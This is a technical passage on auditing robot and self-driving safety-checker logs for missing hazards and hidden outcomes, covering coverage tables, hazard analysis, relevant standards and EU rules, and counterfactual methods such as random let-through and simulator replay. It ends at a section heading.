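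For robots, it helps to choose sources that miss failures for different reasons. Bump sensors and damage found during maintenance are a better pair than two people watching the same video, because both people would miss whatever the camera missed. If a failure caught by one source is likely to be caught by the other too (positive dependence), as is usually the case here, the team should treat the estimate as a rough minimum.

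### Situations with too few similar cases

The methods so far start from failures. A support check instead tests whether the log contains enough cases similar to the one the checker has to judge, whatever their outcome.

The simplest version measures the distance from a new crossing to its nearest neighbours in the log, using features such as speed, load height and distance to the nearest person. The team might flag a crossing if it is farther from its nearest neighbours than 99% of logged crossings are from theirs. Another version fits a probability density to the logged crossings and flags new ones where the density is low. Both versions assume that the features include what makes a crossing dangerous, and that crossings with similar features are similarly dangerous.

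Distance becomes less informative as the number of features grows. Suppose logged crossings are spread evenly over d features, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A box that contains 1% of the crossings must have sides of length

0.01^(1/d)

If crossings are spread evenly, the "nearby" 1% extends over 0.1 of each feature's range with two features, 0.63 with ten and 0.95 with 100. Real sensor data are not spread evenly, which helps, but a camera image has hundreds of thousands of pixels. A harmless change in lighting alters nearly all of them, so it can produce a larger distance than a cable on the floor, which alters very few.

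Teams usually compress the image with a neural network first and measure distances between the compressed versions. This works better, but the check then misses any difference that the network misses. If the network confuses a glass door with an open doorway, for example, the glass door would seem well supported.

Pal and colleagues point out that even good scores for individual inputs are not designed to show how much of a system's work falls in thinly covered situations. A fleet may rarely encounter an input that looks unusual and still spend much of its time in situations with only a few examples each.

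Unusual inputs are also not necessarily dangerous. New floor tape or a Christmas tree may be unlike anything in the log but cause no trouble. Most warehouse collisions happen in ordinary places. If the team flagged the most unusual 1% of crossings, and those included every trailer crossing, it would catch 20 collisions and miss the other 190.

Gupta and colleagues compared the two ideas on 200 driving videos like those used to build their list of failure types and 200 from a separate dataset. A language model used to detect anomalies had F1 scores of 12% on the first set and 50% on the second. A vision-language model used to detect danger scored 54% and 70%, or 71% and 78% with the list of failure types. The anomaly detector worked from written descriptions of the scenes, so lost visual detail may explain some of its lower scores. Unusualness can also be a good warning sign, as it was on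 one of Jadhav and colleagues' simulated test sets.

In another check, the team looks for completed crossings with features similar to those of each stopped crossing. If the checker stopped every robot with a tall load, those stops have no counterparts, though other stops may have many. If the team lowered the stopping threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 in April, March's log contains completed crossings with scores between 0.5 and 0.6, which April's log lacks.

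Finding counterparts is necessary but not enough, because the checker may have reacted to something missing from the log, such as a forklift in the camera image. The comparison is more trustworthy if the team logged every input the checker used.

### What a random labelled sample can certify

The log's labels also need auditing, and a small random sample is enough for some purposes. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) shows this for the related problem of limiting the share of unsafe recordings in a policy's training data without labelling every recording. A recording counts as unsafe if its safety violations add up to more than a set budget.

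A model learns from comparisons of which of two short clips is safer, then scores every recording for safety. The team labels 200 recordings chosen at random from the whole log. A statistical test then checks whether the unsafe share of the highest-scoring 15% could exceed the limit, for example 25%. If that selection passes, the procedure lowers the cut-off and tests again until a selection fails. It certifies the last selection that passed, or nothing if the first one fails.

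In a log of 10,000 recordings, the top 15% contains 1,500, including about 30 of the 200 labelled recordings. The selection passes if at most four of those 30 are unsafe. If more than a quarter of the 1,500 were unsafe, a random sample of 30 would contain four or fewer unsafe recordings less than 10% of the time.

The guarantee holds even if the scoring model is inaccurate, because a poor model only makes the test fail more often. The test did fail often, and the procedure certified selections for only four of 15 simulated tasks with a limit of 25% and for none with a limit of 5%.

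The 10% error rate limits how often the whole procedure ends in a false certificate, but the share of certificates that are false can be much higher. For one simulated robot, fewer than 1% of the random samples led to a certificate, and all of those certificates were wrong. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting the estimated chance of certification with the result.

The certificate covers the recordings, not the policy trained on them. For a simulated swimming robot, only 14.5% of the selected recordings were unsafe, but the resulting policy had an average safety cost of 59, above the limit of 20. All the labels in these experiments came from the simulator, so the results don't include human labelling errors.

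A team could use the same kind of random sample to find hidden failures rather than remove them, since a checker needs failures in its training data. Suppose people review 200 randomly chosen crossings from the 99,790 that the warehouse log marks as successful, and find no collisions. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1.5% on the collision rate, which still allows about 1,500 unrecorded collisions, seven times the 210 in the log. Lowering that limit to 210 collisions would take about 1,400 reviews, all without finding a collision.

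This works only if the team picks the crossings at random and the reviewers can recognise a collision. Reviewing clips that the checker flagged as suspicious may uncover more failures per hour, but it doesn't give such a limit. A limit based on a random sample of one month's log also doesn't apply to the next month, to situations missing from the log, or to what would have happened after a stop.

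### An audit table by situation

The results are easiest to use if the team lists the number of attempts and failures side by side for each situation. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) analysed 479 events from self-driving tests by four companies and found that the companies ranked differently by event count than by events per mile.

Public incident counts also depend on how many incidents people report. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found only 75 self-driving incidents over more than ten years in a database based on media reports, and the average reporting delay was 170 days. They concluded that statistical models of such counts were not enough to determine the risk.

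The table below covers an invented month in which the warehouse checker is active only at blind corners and the edge of the loading dock. The 300 open-aisle crossings past a new glass door are listed separately. An attempt has a known outcome if the robot finished it or failed without being stopped. The last column gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate if nothing had intervened.

| Situation | Attempts | Failures | Stops | Known outcomes | Upper bound |
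|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open aisles | 89,600 | 90 | 0 | 89,600 | 0.12% |
| Past the glass door | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| Past the low trailer | 100 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 28% |
| Blind corners | 10,000 | 20 | 1,070 | 8,930 | 11.4% |
| Towards the dock edge | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| Outdoor yard in snow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The glass door has a perfect record, but its bound is eight times that of the open aisles because the logs contain so few crossings there. The table gives a bound of 11.4% for the blind corners because it counts every stop as a possible collision. Counting only completed crossings would give 0.33%.

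These bounds assume independent attempts and correctly recorded outcomes. If collisions cluster, as Waymo's closed-lane incidents did, the true uncertainty is greater. Even if every assumption holds, about five in 100 such bounds could be too low by chance, so a long table is likely to contain some errors. The team should choose the rows before looking at the failures, because otherwise it may split or merge situations in ways that make the results look better.

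The trailer gets its own row only if somebody recorded where it was parked, because the robot's sensor readings don't show it.

The dock edge and the yard have the same bound but need different responses. The stops at the dock edge can be justified without letting a robot drive off it, but the yard needs new evidence before robots work there. Because robots have never worked in the yard, the logs have no records of it, and it is in the table only because someone thought to add it.

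## Checking the logs against an independent list of hazards

An audit that starts from the logs can only sort or count records, so it cannot identify a hazard that left no record, such as snow in the outdoor yard. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one such approach, in which software extracts movements from urban driving recordings and groups similar ones. The groups show which types of scenario are common and which recordings are redundant, but they don't include situations that were never recorded. Statistical estimates can suggest how often new kinds of failure will occur, but not what they will be.

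To find such gaps, the team can first list the conditions in which the robots have to work and the ways they could cause harm there, and only then check which of these the logs contain.

### From operating conditions to empty cells

The list starts from the operational design domain, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes as the boundaries within which a system has to work properly. For a car, these may include road types, weather and time of day. The warehouse team could take its boundaries from site plans, delivery schedules, accident reports and conversations with staff. The team should do this before looking at the logs, because people who have just read them tend to list what they contain.

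The audit then has five steps:

1. List the conditions, the other people and machines, the robot's actions and the possible sensor faults.
2. Work out which combinations could cause harm, and how serious it would be.
3. Match each logged episode to a combination, or "cell".
4. Mark the cells with few or no known outcomes.
5. Rank those cells by possible harm.

For the second step, engineers can use established methods of hazard analysis. In one of them, system-theoretic process analysis, they examine what happens if each control action is missing, unnecessary, badly timed, or too long or short. Braking too late in front of a person is an obvious hazard, but braking when nothing is in the way could also be one if the robot is carrying a tall load down a ramp.

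The list of people should include anyone who helps the robot remotely. In one of Waymo's school-bus incidents, a remote worker wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were inactive. A list of only buses, lights and road layouts would not have included that mistake.

Matching episodes to cells is often the slowest step, because the logs may not record whether the floor was wet or where the trailer stood. The team may find this in cleaning schedules, delivery records or video. If not, it should mark the condition as unknown, since treating every unlabelled floor as dry would make the dry cells look better covered than they are. The team should count stopped crossings separately because it doesn't know how they would have ended.

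The table ranks four cells from an invented audit. None of the known outcomes is a failure, and the upper bounds again use 95% confidence. The harm score is 100 for a possible serious injury, 10 for major damage and 1 for minor damage. Priority is the product of the expected number of crossings, the upper bound and the harm score.

| Situation | Expected crossings per month | Known outcomes | Upper bound | Harm score | Priority |
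|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking on a wet ramp with a tall load | 5 | 0 | 100% | 100 | 500 |
| Person stepping out from behind a forklift in the dark | 20 | 15 | 18% | 100 | 360 |
| Dirty lens on the camera that checks the load | 10 | 0 | 100% | 10 | 100 |
| Sun glare on the glass door | 300 | 300 | 1.0% | 1 | 3 |

The dirty lens has no known outcomes, but it ranks below the person in the dark because the possible harm is smaller. Priority assumes the worst failure rate that the evidence allows, so it is not a forecast. It also depends on the harm scores, which are judgements. If major damage scored 40 instead of 10, the dirty lens would move up to second place. Once the cells are ranked, the team can run staged tests to fill the most important ones, or keep the robots out of those situations.

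The logs can also reveal gaps in the list. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two coverage measures that de Gelder and colleagues proposed for automated driving. The first is the share of the operational design domain that appears in the recorded scenarios. The second is the share of the driving data that fits a category in the team's scenario catalogue. If 99,400 of the warehouse's 100,000 crossings fit a category, the other 600 are worth reviewing because some may involve a condition that nobody listed. But even a score of 100% on the second measure would not prove the list complete, since a hazard can be missing from both the list and the logs.

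### What combinations of two conditions can prove

The number of cells grows quickly as the team adds factors. Suppose it describes each crossing by five factors with four values each:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Load | None, low, tall, overhanging |
| Floor | Dry, wet, dusty, oily |
| Lighting | Bright, dim, dark, glare |
| Nearest other actor | None, person, forklift, another robot |
| Robot's action | Driving straight, turning, reversing, braking hard |

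Five factors with four values each have 4⁵ = 1,024 full combinations. Software testers often settle for pairwise coverage, which requires every value of each factor to occur at least once with every value of every other factor. The five factors form ten pairs, each with 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so pairwise coverage requires only 160 value pairs.

Each crossing has one value for each factor, so it covers ten of the 160 pairs. It therefore takes at least 16 crossings to cover every pair, and a well-chosen set of 16, or 1.6% of the 1,024 full combinations, is enough.

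A log has pairwise coverage if every pair of listed values occurs together in it at least once. An audit for pairwise coverage finds any pair that is missing. This is useful even for a large log, because 100,000 crossings can include no wet floors in the dark if the cleaners only wash the floor in daylight.

However, pairwise coverage can miss hazards that require three conditions at once. Suppose a robot tips over only if it brakes hard on a wet floor with a tall load. The log may contain tall loads on wet floors, hard braking with tall loads and hard braking on wet floors, but never all three conditions together. The audit would mark all three pairs as covered. There are 640 possible triples of values, and the 16 crossings cover 160 of them, or a quarter. Covering every triple takes at least 64 crossings.

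A pair can also count as covered with very little evidence. After one safe crossing, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 95%, and after 30 it is about 10%. Pairwise coverage is therefore good for finding gaps but poor for deciding whether the checker has enough training data.

The method also doesn't check for conditions that the team left out of the table. For example, snow is not one of the four floor values here.

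### Situation coverage

*Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) develops this kind of audit for testing autonomous robots. The paper proposes measuring how many of the situations a robot could encounter appear in its tests, because more familiar measures can miss situations that the designers forgot.

They describe an imaginary delivery robot that leaves the road to avoid a crash. Its software predicts that it will stop on the grass, but the grass is covered in snow, and the robot slides towards a group of children. If the software distinguishes only dry, wet and icy weather, a team could test every part of it without trying snow. Testing against the written requirements would also miss the problem if none of them covered snow.

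Alexander and colleagues distinguish macro measures of coverage, which are based on what a test contains, such as a map with trees and a parked car, from micro measures, which are based on what the robot does, such as overtaking the car. This difference matters for logs because a shift report showing that forklifts were in the building is macro evidence, but the checker needs records of robots meeting forklifts at close range. Micro measures also make it harder to satisfy a coverage criterion with easy tests that each contain one of the required items.

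Any such measure depends on what Alexander and colleagues call a uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that the robot will behave the same way, or at least fail the same way, in situations that share a cell. Suppose the warehouse team defines "dark" as any light level below 50 lux. If every crossing in that cell took place at 40 lux, the cell looks full, but the camera may fail at 5 lux. Alexander and colleagues suggest basing the divisions on past accidents, a general model of how robots work, or a systematic breakdown of the environment. They warn against relying on situation coverage alone.

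They also argue that the method may reduce shared blind spots. Testers and programmers can make the same wrong assumptions, as Knight and Leveson's experiment suggested. Generating tests from a defined space of situations is less direct than writing each test by hand, so the tests are less likely to repeat the designers' assumptions. This is plausible, but the advantage would shrink if the same people designed the checker and wrote the list.

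The experimental evidence for situation coverage is weaker than the argument for it. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) compared tests chosen by situation coverage with random tests, using a simple simulated car with deliberately inserted faults. The two methods performed similarly, with situation coverage very slightly ahead. The experiment does not settle whether situation coverage is useful for auditing logs, because random tests in a simulator may already be spread fairly evenly over the possible situations, whereas a working robot repeats a few of them thousands of times.

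Researchers have since adapted the method to other kinds of robot. *SASSI* (Lesage and Alexander) applies it to industrial robots that work alongside people, and breaks each interaction between robot and operator into components that tests can combine. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) applies it to a drone in a mine and adds real-time monitoring to detect safety violations.

### Coverage and representativeness in driving data

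Coverage can mean that a dataset contains every important situation, or that it contains them in realistic proportions. *SCOUT* (2025) uses the first meaning, defining scenario coverage as how fully a dataset includes the possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the operational design domain. It argues that developers need lightweight tools to check coverage because exposing a vehicle to every dangerous event is impractical.

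*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) measures how closely a set of scenarios matches the intended operating conditions. It divides variables such as weather, road type and lighting into levels and treats every combination of levels as a category. It then compares how often each category occurs in the scenarios with how often it should occur in operation. If 10% of a fleet's crossings will be on wet floors but only 1% of the logged ones were, this comparison would show the mismatch.

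A log can do well on this measure and still be poor training data for a checker, because a representative sample of 1,000 warehouse crossings would include only one past the low trailer. The team needs realistic proportions to estimate the checker's false alarm rate, but it needs a much larger share of rare hazards to train the checker.

### ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

Industry standards for automated vehicles use similar ideas. A warehouse team doesn't have to follow them, but it can borrow their methods.

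ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. For example, a laser scanner can work as designed and still miss the bed of a low trailer because its beam passes above it. The standard divides scenarios into four groups, shown here with warehouse examples.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An empty aisle in good light | A blind corner |
| Unknown | New floor tape that nobody listed but the robots handle well | The low trailer, before anyone realises that the scanner misses it |

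The aim is to make both hazardous groups small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. Discovering the trailer problem moves it from unknown to known, but the robots will keep hitting trailers until the team adds a lower sensor or bans the robots from that aisle. Analysis and targeted tests deal mainly with known hazards, while long trials in realistic conditions can expose unknown ones. An independent list of hazards can reveal some of the unknown ones before a robot meets them. ISO 21448 sets no universal limit on collisions or minimum number of scenarios, and leaves developers to set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk.

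ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive their data requirements from the system's safety requirements, check the datasets against them, and keep monitoring the system after release. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement*, it requires a well-defined coverage of the operating conditions but leaves the boundaries between categories to more specialised standards or expert judgement. The team therefore still has to decide whether 40 lux and 5 lux belong in the same category, and coarser categories will make the same log look more complete.

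UL 4600 is a standard for autonomous products, especially driverless vehicles. Developers who follow it write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The University of York lists the kinds of evidence as formal analysis, tests of the system from outside, tests of its internal structure, closed-course trials and public-road trials.

UL 4600 also calls for developers to track whether the claims in the safety case remain true in use. If the warehouse team's argument assumes that the checker misses at most 10% of hazards, the team has to keep measuring the miss rate and respond if it rises. However, the outcomes missing from the training log can also be missing from this measurement. UL 4600 does not set a pass mark for safety or a required level of coverage.

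### EU requirements as of December 2026

Two EU laws, the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, contain rules that matter for learned safety checkers. As of early December 2026, none of the requirements below applies yet.

| Rules | What they cover | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Hazard analysis, outside assessment of self-evolving safety components, limits on learned changes | January 20, 2027 |
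| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Training data and feedback loops | December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III; August 2, 2028 for products such as medical devices |
| Machinery versions of the AI Act's high-risk rules | Content not yet settled | By August 2, 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will cover warehouse robots but not ordinary road vehicles. It requires manufacturers to do much of the hazard analysis described above. They must define the machine's limits, including foreseeable misuse, identify the hazards, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. If the machine keeps learning, they must include foreseeable hazards from the intended changes in its behaviour. A manufacturer could therefore use the same list of hazards to meet this requirement and to audit its logs.

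The regulation has stricter rules for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, confirms that an outside body must assess them. If the component is built into a robot, this requirement applies only to the component, not to the whole robot.

The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving". A monitor that refits its last layer after every episode clearly seems to qualify. It is less clear whether a checker qualifies if the team retrains it in the office and installs it as a fixed version.

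Several of the technical requirements affect retraining. The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function during the hazard analysis, and the design must prevent the machine or its operators from changing settings in ways that could be dangerous, including while the machine is learning. Letting the robots' own software switch off the checker at blind corners after a month with few collisions would probably break this rule. An adaptive alarm threshold would probably need fixed limits on how far it can move.

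The Machinery Regulation also requires self-evolving machines to record data on the decisions of their safety software and keep it for one year. The only stated purpose is to show the authorities that the machine complies, so the rule does not require anyone to use the records to look for missing hazards. The regulation sets no minimum number of hazardous situations in the training data and no maximum miss rate.

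The AI Act has more detailed rules on data. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the particular setting in which the system will work. Providers of high-risk systems must identify data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. They must also check the data for biases that could affect health and safety, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

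These rules cover most of the problems with deployment logs, including missing situations, wrong labels and feedback from the checker's own decisions. Providers may combine datasets to meet the data standards, so they can supplement a log that lacks important hazards. But Article 10 sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative" and no minimum number of examples of a rare hazard. A provider could argue that one trailer crossing in 1,000 is representative because it matches normal operation. The completeness requirement is a better basis for requiring more examples.

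The feedback-loop clause on the European Commission's *Article 15* page applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. It requires developers to eliminate the risk of biased outputs influencing future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and to take suitable measures against any loops that remain. It sets no limit on the strength of a loop and gives no method for measuring it. The clause clearly covers a checker that learns on the robot. It is less certain whether it covers a fixed checker that the manufacturer replaces every month, though this can create the same feedback loop.

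These two articles will not apply directly to most industrial robots. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules and exempted machinery from most of them. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on subjects such as data, accuracy, record-keeping and monitoring after sale. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows European workplace-safety policy, notes that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

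From January 2027, manufacturers may therefore need an outside assessment of a self-evolving checker for more than a year before the machinery rules include an equivalent of Article 10. Until then, they can use relevant standards written for the AI Act to show that a high-risk checker meets the machinery requirements.

The Omnibus also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. The definition includes components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure would endanger them. It excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety. The definition would cover a monitor that stops a robot before it hits someone, but probably not one that detects failed grasps just to save time. If a team later starts using the grasp monitor to protect people, it should check the training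 data again, because the log may contain thousands of examples of dropped boxes but none of a person within reach of the arm.

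## Finding out what would have happened after a stop

A hazard list can show that the logs contain no snow, but not how a stopped crossing would have ended. At the warehouse's blind corners, the checker stops 1,070 crossings a month. Without the stops, 80 of these would have ended in a collision, but the team cannot read that number from the log. The team can estimate it in four main ways.

| Method | What the team has to assume | Main risk |
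|---|---|---|
| Random let-through: a small, random share of flagged crossings goes ahead | Chance alone decides which ones go ahead, and staff treat them like any other crossing | A few real collisions |
| Silent operation: the checker records its verdict but stops nothing | The trial period is typical | Every collision that the checker would have prevented |
| Replay: a simulator continues from the moment of the stop | Simulated robots, objects and people behave like real ones | Convincing but wrong labels |
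| Later human judgement: reviewers study the recording | The recording contains enough to predict the outcome | Mistakes that all the reviewers share |

### Random let-through

If the team releases a random share r of flagged crossings, each released crossing represents 1/r flagged ones:

estimated hidden collisions = collisions among released crossings / r

With r = 5%, about 54 of the 1,070 flagged crossings go ahead and about 4 of them end in a collision. Counting each of these collisions 20 times gives about 80. This is inverse probability weighting, which works here because every flagged crossing has a 5% chance of going ahead. Adding the 20 collisions among unflagged crossings gives about 100 in 10,000, the true rate of 1%.

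One month's estimate is very rough. The number of collisions among the released crossings has a variance of 80 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 3.8, so its standard deviation is 1.95. Multiplying by 20 gives the estimate a standard error of 39. Two collisions would give an estimate of 40, and six would give 120. About one month in 60 would have no collisions among the released crossings, making the estimate zero.

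A more precise estimate requires more collisions. When r is small, the relative error is about 1/√k, where k is the number of collisions among released crossings. Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes nearly 100 collisions, or two years at four a month. Releasing a somewhat larger share of crossings would produce those collisions sooner but would hardly reduce the number needed.

The software should make one random draw per crossing and store the probability it used. If it drew again every time the score reached the threshold, a crossing with ten flagged moments would have almost no chance of finishing. Staff should not know which crossings are releases, because someone ready to press the stop button could change the outcome.

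The share released can vary with the risk score. Suppose 1,000 of the flagged crossings score just above the threshold and include 40 of the hidden collisions, while the other 70 score very high and include the remaining 40. The team could release 10% of the borderline crossings and none of the others. It would again see about four collisions and estimate 40 for the borderline group, with a standard error of 19. It would know only that the high scorers include between 0 and 70 hidden collisions. That may be enough, since a small change in the threshold would affect only the borderline group.

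### A test that stopped half the alarmed episodes

Jadhav and colleagues tested whether weighting released crossings improves a checker trained on them. They used five sets of simulated tasks and their monitor, which refits its last layer after every episode. At the first alarm, each episode had a 50% chance of continuing. Otherwise, they treated it as stopped and did not use its outcome to refit the last layer.

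Without weighting, the monitor's AUROC was between 0.004 lower and 0.006 higher than that of a monitor trained on every outcome. When each continued episode counted twice, it was between 0.019 lower and 0.002 higher. Losing the outcomes therefore changed the ranking little, and weighting did not clearly help.

This was a mild case, because half of the alarmed episodes still supplied an outcome, compared with 5% in the warehouse example and none with a fixed threshold. Failures were also common, at 12 to 81% of episodes depending on the conditions, so the monitor still had many to learn from. Every outcome, including those withheld from the last layer, still updated the alarm threshold. With a 5% release rate, the weights would be 20 instead of 2, and the next checker could depend heavily on the outcomes of four crossings.

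Jadhav and colleagues did not run this test on their real-robot recordings, which contain far fewer outcomes. When they hid a random half of the outcomes in those recordings, AUROC fell by 0.06.

### When a release is indefensible

At the blind corners, 7.5% of flagged crossings would end in a collision, compared with 0.22% of unflagged ones. Deliberately letting flagged robots continue may be reasonable if the aisle is closed to people and the worst result is a dented shelf, but it is indefensible if the robot could hit someone who has not agreed to the experiment. There is also no reason to release a robot that is heading for the dock edge.

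Releasing robots at lower speed is safer, but it measures only the risk of a slow crossing. A robot that takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 1.6 metres to stop from 2 m/s, but only about 0.2 metres from 0.5 m/s. If a forklift appears one metre ahead, the slow robot stops in time and the log records a success, although a robot at full speed would have hit the forklift.

The team can recover some of this information by recording how far away the forklift was when it appeared, then calculating whether a faster robot could have stopped. The answer depends on the braking model. A slower robot also reaches the corner later and may meet different traffic.

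On a closed test site, the team can run the robot at full speed into the path of a foam forklift. This measures how often the robot hits a forklift that appears at a given distance, but not how often forklifts appear there. If the robot hits the foam forklift in 60% of trials, and ordinary logs show a forklift appearing at that distance in 1% of crossings, the robot would hit a forklift in an estimated 0.6% of crossings. This estimate becomes less reliable the more the staged situation differs from the real one.

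### Apple tasting

Learning theorists have studied how many mistakes a learner must make to get this kind of information. In the apple tasting problem, a learner must taste or discard each apple in a series, and finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Tasting a bad apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes. For a safety checker, letting the robot proceed corresponds to tasting, so a collision corresponds to tasting a bad apple and a needless stop to discarding a good one.

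Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, describe a method from Helmbold and colleagues, who first studied the problem. It starts with an algorithm that, if it saw every outcome, would taste at most M₊ bad apples and discard at most M₋ good ones. The method adds random tastings. Over T apples, the expected number of mistakes is then at most

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

If M₊ is 10 and M₋ is 4, the limit is 410 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, or 4.1%. In a million decisions, the limit is 4,010, or 0.4%. Mistakes continue, but they become a smaller share of all decisions.

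Raman and colleagues assume that one of the rules the algorithm can learn predicts every outcome perfectly. They prove that the number of unavoidable mistakes then either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to √T or T, depending on the set of possible rules. For example, if exactly one kind of crossing is dangerous, the learner can allow everything until the first collision and then stop that kind, so it makes only one mistake. Mistakes grow with √T when exactly one kind is safe among infinitely many dangerous ones, because trying every new kind causes many collisions, while refusing them all means rejecting the safe kind every time it appears.

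STAP, one of Helmbold and colleagues' algorithms, provides a simple release rule. According to *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020), STAP sometimes tastes an apple even though it predicts that the apple is bad. It does so with probability √((m + 1)/t), where t counts the apples it has already tasted and m counts its mistakes. The probability is 20% after 3 mistakes in 100 tastings, and 2% if there are still only 3 mistakes after 10,000 tastings.

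Brantley and colleagues used STAP in a program that labels text and decides when to consult an expert. An unnecessary tasting there adds one extra question, whereas in the warehouse it can cause a collision. The mistake limits also count a collision and a needless stop equally, so a robotics team would need a much lower release rate than STAP's. The team could still follow STAP in releasing fewer crossings as evidence accumulates. Keeping the rate above zero would prevent the checker from ending up refusing every crossing permanently.

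### Silent operation

In silent operation, the checker records when it would have raised an alarm but never intervenes. The team then sees the outcome of every crossing and doesn't need to weight the data. But a silent month at the blind corners would have 100 collisions, including the 80 that an active checker would have prevented. Letting 5% of flagged crossings proceed would add only about four collisions to the usual 20.

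A silent trial of a new checker is much safer if the old one stays active. Suppose the new checker flags 500 of the 8,930 crossings that the old one allowed, and 12 of those 500 ended in a collision. The team then knows that the other 488 stops would have been needless. The trial can therefore show whether to add stops, but it can't show whether to remove any, because the team learns nothing about crossings that the old checker stopped and the new one would have allowed.

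Staff should not see the silent alarms, because a warned operator might take over and hide what the robot would have done. A short trial can also mislead if conditions vary. For example, a silent week would reveal roughly a quarter of a month's hidden collisions, but it might fall in the only week without late deliveries.

### Fleets with different thresholds

Some organisations already have decision-makers who differ in strictness. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses these differences in a method called contraction, which applies to courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random. The analyst starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, whose cases have the fewest hidden outcomes. An algorithm ranks these defendants by risk, and the analyst removes the riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The outcomes of those who remain show how the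 algorithm would perform at the stricter rate.

Robot fleets with different thresholds could supply the same kind of evidence. Suppose a lenient fleet stops only 200 of 10,000 crossings at blind corners and has 65 collisions among the other 9,800. The team wants to compare a new checker with the current one, which stops 1,070 crossings and allows 20 collisions. It takes three steps:

1. Score the lenient fleet's 9,800 completed crossings with the new checker.
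2. Remove the 870 with the highest scores, which brings the total number of stops to 1,070.
3. Count the collisions among the remaining 8,930.

If 15 remain, the new checker looks slightly better than the current one, although a difference of five could easily be chance.

The calculation assumes that the new checker would also have stopped the 200 crossings that the lenient fleet stopped. It cannot evaluate a checker that stops fewer crossings than that fleet. The two fleets' crossings must also be comparable, so fleets from warehouses with different layouts would be a poor choice.

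A better design is to randomly assign each shift in the same building a strict or a lenient threshold. Crossings that score between the two thresholds are then let through at random, depending on the shift. If one shift in ten is lenient, each of these completed crossings gets a weight of 10.

The totals are useful even without a new checker. The strict fleet makes 870 more stops and has 45 fewer collisions, so about 5% of its extra stops prevented a collision. Learning this meant accepting the lenient fleet's extra collisions.

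Contraction uses differences between decision-makers only to evaluate a checker, while *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) also uses them to train one. In a test with loan records and ten simulated loan officers, the method's advantage over training only on the visible outcomes grew as the selection bias increased.

### Replay from the same state in a simulator

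A simulator can continue from the moment of a stop without putting anyone at risk. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a test platform for self-driving cars that sends the scene to a traffic simulator after a human takeover. The driving system carries on in the simulator, so that engineers can identify unnecessary takeovers. According to statistics the paper cites, drivers initiate 77% of takeovers without a system failure prompting them.

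*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) reports results from 6.1 million miles that Waymo cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators on board. After each takeover, Waymo ran the car's software version in a simulator, using the recorded motion and sensor data, to simulate the next few seconds. It then checked whether the car's simulated path overlapped the recorded path of another road user. If so, Waymo replaced that road user's recorded movement with a model of how people brake or swerve, and checked again.

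This second check prevents false collisions. Suppose the car slows down for a pedestrian, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't crossing and speeds up again. In the simulation, the car continues to slow down and the recorded car behind drives into it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

More than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no simulated contact. Counting every takeover as a failure would therefore have greatly overstated the number of failures, although most takeovers had nothing to do with safety. The simulations found 29 contacts that the operators had apparently prevented. There were 18 actual contacts, including any in a further 65,000 driverless miles, so a log of actual contacts would have left out 62% of the combined total of 47.

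Both numbers depend on the model of human reactions. The model gives each road user a single fixed response, although real reaction times vary. Because it runs only when the first check finds an overlap, it could miss a contact that another driver avoided by reacting to the operator's manoeuvre. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations informative but not definitive. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) also rejects relying entirely on either simulation or actual driving to decide whether a system is ready.

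Nobody can check such a label directly, because each real drive has only one outcome. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) avoids this problem by rerunning the same simulation with the car taking a different action. The answer is exact, but only for that simulation, where the other vehicle follows a fixed script and never reacts.

A replay can also test whether the robot could still have been saved. Mootz and colleagues simulate a proposed action, then run the backup manoeuvre, and label the action a hazard if the backup fails. This method suits a filter that can intervene at every step. However, the labels are valid only for that backup, so an action labelled safe when the brakes are good may be a hazard once they wear.

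### RESCUE and the value of stopping

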